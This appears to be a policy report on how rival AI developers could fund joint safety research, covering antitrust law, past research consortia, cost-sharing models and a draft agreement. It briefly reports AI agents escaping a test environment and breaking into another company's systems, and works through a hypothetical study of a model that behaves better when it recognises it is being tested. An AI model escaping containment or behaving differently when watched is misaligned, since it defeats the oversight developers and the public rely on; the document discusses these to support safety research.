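| Evaluation methods | Little, because each company applies them to its own models | Publish the method but keep some test questions secret |
| Incident reports | Hints about unreleased models | Use a neutral body that removes commercial details |
| Safety techniques | Sometimes a better product | Decide project by project |
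| Training details | Years of expensive trial and error | Show them to evaluators under a duty of confidence |
| Model internals | Clues to how the model works and how to imitate it | Allow study on the developer's premises |
| Weights | The model itself | Keep them on the developer's machines |

Evaluation methods are the easiest place to start, though a company that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them.

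Incident reports are hard to share because they can contain commercially sensitive information. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Every developer needed to know how the agents got out. But most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so a full report would also reveal to competitors what OpenAI's next product could do. A neutral body could describe how the agents escaped and leave out other details about the model.

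Developers have good reason to share information. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but incident sharing is not among the recommendations the paper singles out as good for those businesses.

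### A joint test and a joint delay

Sharing information can also break the law. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they can condemn them without examining their actual effects.

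Suppose three developers each pay a university $4 million to develop a method for detecting whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Each receives the method, uses it on its own models and decides for itself when to release them. The research would have cost any one of them $12 million alone, and their customers lose nothing. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the companies would have a strong case.

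Now suppose the same three agree that none of them will release a new model for six months. Their customers have to wait for better products, and no company has to fear that another will get ahead. This looks like an agreement to limit output, and a court might refuse to consider the safety argument. Holland & Knight draws the same contrast between companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables, and companies that agree to slow down.

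In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could lead to dangerous buildings. AI developers who agreed to delay their models for safety would be making much the same argument.

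Some arrangements fall between the joint test and the joint delay. Felstead discusses a proposal in which every developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to pause certain work if any developer's model fails a safety test. The developers sign no contracts with one another. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests could help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, though the legal risk would remain. A company that decides independently to pause does not break competition law, and neither do companies that pause because a law requires it.

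Even the joint test could become a problem if the three companies agreed to release only models that passed it. A company that helped set the pass mark would then have some influence over when its rivals could sell their products. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral sees this danger in shared safety thresholds generally. Partners in a research project can avoid this by leaving each company free to decide how to use the results.

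### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress has already given joint research some protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which extended the 1984 law that SEMATECH's founders relied on, covers experiments, the development of testing techniques and the exchange of research information. That would include most joint work on safety tests.

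The Act requires courts to judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason. The partners can also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two agencies that enforce federal competition law, within 90 days of signing. The notification must name the members and describe the venture's aims, and the government publishes a notice. In return, the partners face lower damages if they lose a case about the work they described.

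Competition law normally awards a successful plaintiff three times its losses. If customers proved that the joint test had cost them $50 million, the developers would owe $150 million, or $50 million if they had filed a notification. The Act also lets a venture recover its legal fees in some cases it wins.

This protection has several gaps.

- The partners can still lose under the rule of reason.
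- The Act does not cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the research does not reasonably require. It also excludes agreements to divide markets or to restrict how members sell their products.
- The guarantee applies to people "making or performing a contract", so researchers who merely swap findings by telephone may not have it.

A joint delay would probably fall outside the Act. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

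### Research agreements in Europe and Britain

The European Union automatically exempts many research agreements from its competition rules under Regulation 2023/1066. If the partners already compete, their combined market share must normally be no more than 25%. All partners must have full access to the results, though a university can agree to use them only for further research. The partners lose the exemption if they agree to limit output or fix prices.

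Britain's rules are similar and use the same 25% limit. For research into entirely new products, they also include a test of whether at least three comparable research efforts would remain outside the agreement.

Three leading AI developers could easily exceed the limit, depending on how regulators defined the market. Their agreement would not then be illegal, but they would have to show themselves that its benefits justified any harm to competition. An open licence for the results would help in both places, because it would give everyone, including every partner, full access. A joint delay would probably get little sympathy, however, since the EU's competition chief has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

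### Whether fear of the law is a good excuse

Felstead accepts that most joint safety research is probably already legal. He worries that companies under commercial pressure will avoid it anyway, because even a failed lawsuit or investigation is expensive and takes up a lot of time.

The government made the uncertainty worse in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for partners with a combined market share of up to 20%, and for research where at least three independent rivals were doing similar work. The largest AI developers might not have qualified, but they could at least see from the guidelines how officials would judge them. In February 2026 the agencies asked for views on a replacement, but they had not issued one by the summer.

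The risk of a lawsuit is real. The Center for AI Safety reports that one suit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. However, that case is about an alleged slowdown, not joint research.

Officials from both parties think the companies exaggerate the problem. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman under President Trump, said a request for regulation together with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both remarks and an offer from the antitrust division's current head to meet any developer with a concern.

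Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. If the largest developers agreed on a standard requiring $20 million of testing per model, they could all afford it, but a small competitor could not. Some smaller companies have raised similar concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company needed no waiver from competition law to work on safety with Anthropic and Google. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. They wanted it for a coordinated slowdown, which carries a much greater legal risk than joint safety research.

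Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, even for safety agreements that slowed the release of new abilities, but many wanted official guidance. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department explains how it would probably respond to a proposed project. The letter would not stop a private lawsuit. Together with notification, though, it would remove much of the uncertainty about a joint test, so a developer that has tried neither has little reason to blame the law for its lack of joint research.

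Congress may still create a narrow exemption from competition law. A 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models, but still let the government seek a court order against anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports this approach, which follows a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a bill that would let AI developers share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal from them. The bill would cover warnings and incident reports but not an agreement to delay releases, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill, according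 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Congress had not finished the defence bill at the start of December.

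## The cases compared, and a draft agreement for rival AI developers

Even if Congress passes the Banks–Schiff bill, rival developers that want to do research together will still have to write their own agreement. They can borrow plenty of terms from earlier arrangements. The first table compares who paid for the main arrangements and who directed them. The second compares what happened to the results and how the partners dealt with rivalry. A dash marks a term that does not apply or has no clear public figure.

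| Case | Who paid | Who chose the problems | Who hosted the work | Overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | US government | Civilian specialists and military officers | Universities and companies | Flat rates on salaries, then audits |
| Los Alamos | US government | Government | A laboratory under university management | All costs plus a modest fixed payment |
| SEMATECH | Companies and the Defense Department, about half each | Member companies | Its own factory, and suppliers | Part of its own budget |
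| SRC | Companies, with DARPA for some centres | Companies, though academics chose the methods | Universities | Negotiated with universities |
| SGC | Drug companies, governments and charities | Funders, in confidence | University laboratories | – |
| HEI | EPA and industry, about half each | Its own committee, after consulting sponsors | Universities | Capped in its 2025 grant |
| AI Forge | Mainly defence and science agencies | Officials, with advice from companies | Universities | Inside a $1.5 million limit |
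| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropies | Academics, after screening by AISI staff | Universities and others worldwide | None, 20% of labour costs, or calculated |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies, with some philanthropies | Mainly companies | Companies and grantees | – |

| Case | Who owned inventions | Who could read the results | How it dealt with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
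| OSRD | Mostly the government | People who needed to know | A neutral body held drug companies' secrets |
| Los Alamos | Mostly the government | Staff inside the fence | – |
| SEMATECH | SEMATECH, which at first licensed only members | Members first | Worked on equipment they all bought |
| SRC | Universities | Everyone, but members sooner | Gave every member a free licence |
| SGC | Nobody, since it took no patents | Everyone at once | Kept companies' requests confidential |
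| HEI | – | Everyone, with an independent commentary | Kept sponsors' staff off its committees |
| AI Forge | Universities, under open licences | Everyone | Offered no exclusive rights |
| Alignment Project | Grantees, with a broad licence for DSIT | Usually everyone | Pooled companies' money with other funds |
| Frontier Model Forum | – | Members, for warnings | Left members to decide what to share |

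### What went together

OSRD and Los Alamos combined secrecy with government ownership, and the government was also the main customer. Where companies expected to use the results themselves, the partners mostly chose to publish them and license them to everyone who paid. A company has little reason to fund research if a rival can stop it from using the results.

Rivals cooperated most easily on things they needed but did not sell, such as chip-making machines and the shapes of proteins. HEI is the exception, because vehicle makers helped pay for research into whether their own products killed people. HEI needed a second sponsor with different interests and a separate committee to check the work. AI safety research will often resemble HEI's work more than SEMATECH's, since a good test of a model can embarrass the company that made it.

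Companies also trusted a neutral body with secrets in the malaria programme. But none of the older arrangements let academics study the inner workings of rivals' main products and publish what they found. HEI's reanalysis combined confidential data with full publication, though the researchers who held the data had asked for the reanalysis. An AI safety agreement would have to combine terms that have not previously gone together.

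Some of the best-known successes also depended on circumstances that nobody can write into a contract. Radar research took place during a war and had a large military customer. A falling dollar helped American chip makers, and drug companies supported public genetic data because they feared other companies' patents. The best evidence that shared research can last in ordinary times is that SEMATECH's members kept paying after their federal subsidy ended and that the SRC has survived for more than forty years.

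### When a company will pay

A simple model shows why goodwill is not enough. Suppose five developers could all use a better test for deception in AI models. The research would cost $60 million and be worth $150 million to society. Each developer would gain $15 million of that value, and everyone else would share the remaining $75 million.

Let *V* be the total value, *a* the fraction that each company gains, *C* the cost, *s* the share of the cost that the government pays and *n* the number of companies. Then:

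one company gains by paying alone if *aV* > (1 − *s*)*C*

every company gains from an equal split if *aV* > (1 − *s*)*C* ÷ *n*

| Government's share | Left for companies | One company pays alone | Five companies split the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | It loses $45 million | Each gains $3 million |
| Half | $30 million | It loses $15 million | Each gains $9 million |
| Three-quarters | $15 million | It breaks even | Each gains $12 million |

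If the government matched private money dollar for dollar, roughly the arrangement at SEMATECH and HEI, none of these companies would act alone. The government would have to pay more than three-quarters of the cost. If the five companies split the cost equally, each would benefit even without public money, but each would still prefer the other four to pay, because it would then gain the full $15 million.

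A threshold pledge removes that temptation. Each company promises $12 million on condition that all five do, and an intermediary returns the money if anyone refuses, so a company that signs risks nothing if another drops out. A company that refuses loses its own $3 million gain.

The margin is thin, however. If one company expected to gain only $10 million, it would refuse to pay $12 million and the project would fail. If the government covered half the cost, the company's share would be $6 million and it would sign. If all five companies expected to gain only $10 million each, their combined gain would be less than the cost, and no pledge could work without public money.

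Public money can also encourage a company to hold out. If the fifth company refused to join the half-funded project, the other four could each pay $7.5 million and still come out $7.5 million ahead. The fifth might therefore refuse, expecting them to continue without it. The intermediary can prevent this only if it really must cancel the project when a company refuses, or if members get something that outsiders do not, such as contact with the researchers and a say in choosing the problems.

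The model leaves out one important cost. A developer may lose customers if the new test shows that its AI model is worse than its rivals', and it may fear this enough to refuse even a free test.

### Proposals for new institutions

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends that the Commerce Department sponsor an FFRDC to study and evaluate AI models. Its main argument is about staff, because an FFRDC could pay more than the civil service and let its researchers publish. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much.

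A trial version with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up. Under the proposal, the sponsor would set the objectives and leave the methods to the laboratory, but it notes that closer oversight by the Energy Department has led to complaints of micromanagement.

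*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the same organisation, instead proposes enlarging the existing Commerce centre. It estimates setup costs of $155 million to $275 million, followed by a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. The centre would need computers secure enough to hold companies' model weights, because some tests require the weights. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, which would bring influence but might make rival companies hesitate to confide in the director. Both plans would still depend on companies to provide their closed models, although the second suggests studying whether the government needs new powers to demand access.

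A "CERN for AI" would be much larger. The name comes from the European physics laboratory whose member countries share expensive machines. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies. They would first build secure chips and data centres, then combine their safety research, and only then work together on AI far beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute its benefits around the world.

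In the second stage, rivals would test one another's models for faults, and outside scientists would study the models' internals on site or through specially designed connections. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that the best safety engineer currently helps only one developer, and that a single project with a long lead could slow down. He accepts that such a project could also become an ineffective bureaucracy or concentrate too much power. He leaves open how companies would make money from the inventions, a question that may take up most of their negotiations.

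Plans with this name vary widely. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites one with a budget of €35 billion and 3,000 staff. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, proposes a more modest multilateral institute at an American university. Several allied governments would fund it, and the NSF would be its main American partner. It could later become an FFRDC.

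In *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, Watney proposes funding independent laboratories instead of individual university projects. Each of 20 laboratories would receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, and no more than 70% could win a second term. A laboratory could change direction without applying for a new grant. This would suit AI research, though the proposal covers science in general.

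The NSF has since started its own X-Labs programme, with large multiyear awards for full-time teams. It wants them to develop technology to the point where private investors will take over. A safety laboratory with that goal could come under pressure to sell a method that every developer ought to have for free.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what the American government should do if it took direct control of developing AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether it should take control. The safeguards she proposes include a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the training of a new model, a separate team to measure the risks, and a protected way for staff to dispute decisions. These would be valuable in a company too, but a single national project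 would rely more on its own board and risk team because it would have no domestic rival to test its models.

The essay *Industrializing a small field* focuses more on people than on institutions. It notes that Vannevar Bush personally recruited a few senior academics, who then mobilised many others, whereas AI safety funders mostly invite applications and wait. It recommends that funders approach whole computer science groups with funding ready.

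One of its examples is Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, whose work on cryptography between parties that might cheat has become useful for verifying claims about AI. The essay reports no public sign that a safety funder had approached them. Direct recruitment would be cheap to try under any of the other proposals, but recruiters tend to call people they already know, so Senator Kilgore's complaint about OSRD would soon apply again.

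Companies may be more willing to join than these plans suggest. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed a consortium led by DARPA and the NSF. Companies would provide models and computing in return for early results and shared rights. AI Forge later adopted a similar structure but chose open licences.

Britain has since won larger public commitments for a narrower purpose. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the government has committed £100 million to an independent non-profit, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will each give £100 million in credits. Google DeepMind will provide experts and access to its models. Three rivals have agreed to support one laboratory, but it will use their models to study biological threats. This requires much less of the companies than letting academics look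 for faults inside the models.

### A draft agreement

The developers already have some contact to build on. OpenAI's policy chief said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Google and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The draft below illustrates an agreement the developers might sign with universities and a government. It is not a legal text, and its figures are invented.

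1. A new non-profit holds the money and signs the contracts. The companies and the government each provide half of its budget, and the pledges take effect only if all the founding companies sign. Companies may pay partly in computing, valued at what it costs them to provide.
2. The government and the companies must both approve the board, but no board member may work for a funder. One committee chooses projects and another reviews the results. Anyone may suggest a problem in confidence, and a quarter of the research budget goes to problems that no funder has suggested.
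3. Information falls into three tiers. Papers, code and methods are open. Details that would help an attacker are restricted for a limited time to named people at the universities and developers. Weights and training records are company-held, so researchers study them on the developer's machines under a duty of confidence.
4. The non-profit pays each university's full negotiated overheads and states them in the budget. The same rate applies to public and private money. Security staff count as a direct cost.
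5. Universities own their inventions and release safety methods under an open licence that covers patents. Developers keep their models but preserve the versions studied for two years, so that other researchers can check the work.
6. A developer has 30 days to identify its confidential details in a draft paper. During the same period, the review committee can decide to hold back details that would help an attacker before a defence exists, for no more than 60 days from the date of the draft. After that, only the government can keep them secret, by classifying them.
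7. No funder can block a finding. A panel that the funders do not control settles disputes, and the published paper explains what kind of information the authors removed.
8. The companies do not discuss prices, product plans or release dates. A competition lawyer attends their meetings, the partners notify the American authorities of the venture, and each company decides alone how to use the results.
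9. A company can leave with a year's notice but must continue to fund, and give access to, any project it has already accepted. The non-profit keeps enough cash in reserve to pay students for a year if a funder leaves.

The rule about valuing computing prevents a form of overcharging that is easy to miss. Suppose a developer contributes computing that has a list price of $9 million but costs it $3 million to provide. If the government matched the list price, taxpayers would put in three dollars for every dollar the company spent.

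Universities would also need a lawyer to check that clause 6 preserves their export exemption for fundamental research.

### One project on two rivals' models

Suppose Company A suspects that its model behaves well partly because it recognises when it is being tested. The company suggests the problem in confidence. The committee chooses a university team that plans to look inside the model for a pattern of activity that appears when the model treats a situation as a test. Company B agrees to let the team study its model too.

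The project's direct costs are $900,000, including a security engineer. Overheads of 50% on $800,000 of this add $400,000, so the non-profit pays $1.3 million and the university has no shortfall.

For the first few months, the team uses a model that anyone can download. The team writes code to find the signal, then code to suppress it and check whether it affects the model's behaviour. This code belongs to the open tier, so the university will have a usable method even if both companies leave.

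Two researchers then run the same code at each company. They may take away agreed summary figures, but not weights or detailed records of the model's internal activity. They do not discuss one company's results with the other.

In Company A's model, suppressing the signal raises the rate of forbidden actions in simulated tasks from 2% to 9%. In Company B's model, the rate stays at 3%. If suppressing other patterns of similar size has no such effect, the team can reasonably conclude that A's model behaved better because it recognised the tests. The result for B is harder to interpret. Its model may behave the same way whether or not it expects a test, or the team's method may have missed the signal. The paper has to give both explanations, though B will probably prefer the first for commercial reasons.

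Each company first sees only the part of the draft about its own model. Company A asks the team to remove the signal's exact location because it would give competitors a clue to the model's design, and the team agrees. A also wants the 9% figure removed because it thinks the simulated tasks exaggerate the danger. The panel refuses, but A can publish a reply.

A reviewer then notices that the suppression code could also weaken the safeguards on downloadable models. The team publishes the rest of the paper when the first 30 days end, but holds back that code until the 60 days are up, while developers look for a defence. Even if Company A has released a newer model by the time the paper appears, another university can still repeat the experiment on the preserved version.

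Company A can now retrain its model, improve its monitoring or delay its next release. It must decide alone, because agreeing with B to delay both companies' releases could break competition law.

### Where the draft could fail

Universities would still have much less computing power than the developers, but this matters less for studying finished models than for training new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for an enlarged centre cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to verify and evaluate frontier models. The higher figure is about 3% of the 16,000-chip cluster on which Meta trained one of its Llama models.

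The draft also lets researchers use the developers' own machines. That access is not enough for a team that wants to know whether a different training method would have prevented the fault. Finding out might require training a large model several times, and the developer would probably have to run the experiment itself while the academics observed.

A developer could also withhold what researchers need, for instance by offering for study a model that behaves better than the one it sells. The non-profit could check a released model by putting the same few thousand questions to the study version and the public service and comparing the pattern of answers, but it could not check an unreleased model this way.

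In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that worries about disclosure are manageable because leading companies probably already know much of the general technical information their rivals would publish. They point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020. But they accept that some recent breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication, and these may be the ones a safety researcher needs to see. The non-profit can publish what access each developer refused but cannot force a developer to grant it, so a legislature would have to require access where a refusal leaves a serious risk unexamined.

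Funders could capture the agenda simply by wanting the same thing. HEI's sponsors had different interests, but a government that wants its AI industry to succeed may welcome good news as much as the companies do. Wallsten warns that industry-funded bodies tend to drift towards consensus, and that founders have the most influence when they write the rules. Setting aside a quarter of the budget for other people's problems would only partly address this. The non-profit should also look for a funder that loses money when models fail, such as an insurer, or a foreign government whose citizens depend on models made elsewhere.

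The draft is weakest against the objection that safety research can make models more capable, as training on human feedback did. Restricting the results would not help, because the developers most able to use them would be among those allowed to see them, and an open licence would spread them even further.

The committee therefore has to consider the danger before it funds a project, by asking whether a company with no interest in safety would want the result. It would usually approve tests and monitoring tools, and look much harder at new training methods. It would sometimes guess wrong, but a rule strict enough to prevent every mistake would exclude some of the most useful safety research.

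Finally, governments can close or redirect the bodies they pay for, as the Commerce Department did with Natcast. Universities can do the same, and Wallsten notes that Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though the institute still had money. He also counts the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as a decline. That seems premature, since *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the government gave the institute extra funding in October 2026.

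Wallsten's remedy is an endowment that funders cannot take back. He proposes a small institute for research on AI governance, with a budget of about $12 million a year. If it spent 5% of its endowment annually, it would need $240 million. At the same rate, a non-profit with an annual budget of $60 million would need $1.2 billion, which is probably too much to expect from rivals that have not yet signed an agreement.

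A smaller endowment could pay the core staff who manage the contracts and look after the students, while annual contributions funded the research. If the government then withdrew, the companies' half could keep some projects going, provided enough of it was in cash, because computing credits cannot pay students' stipends.
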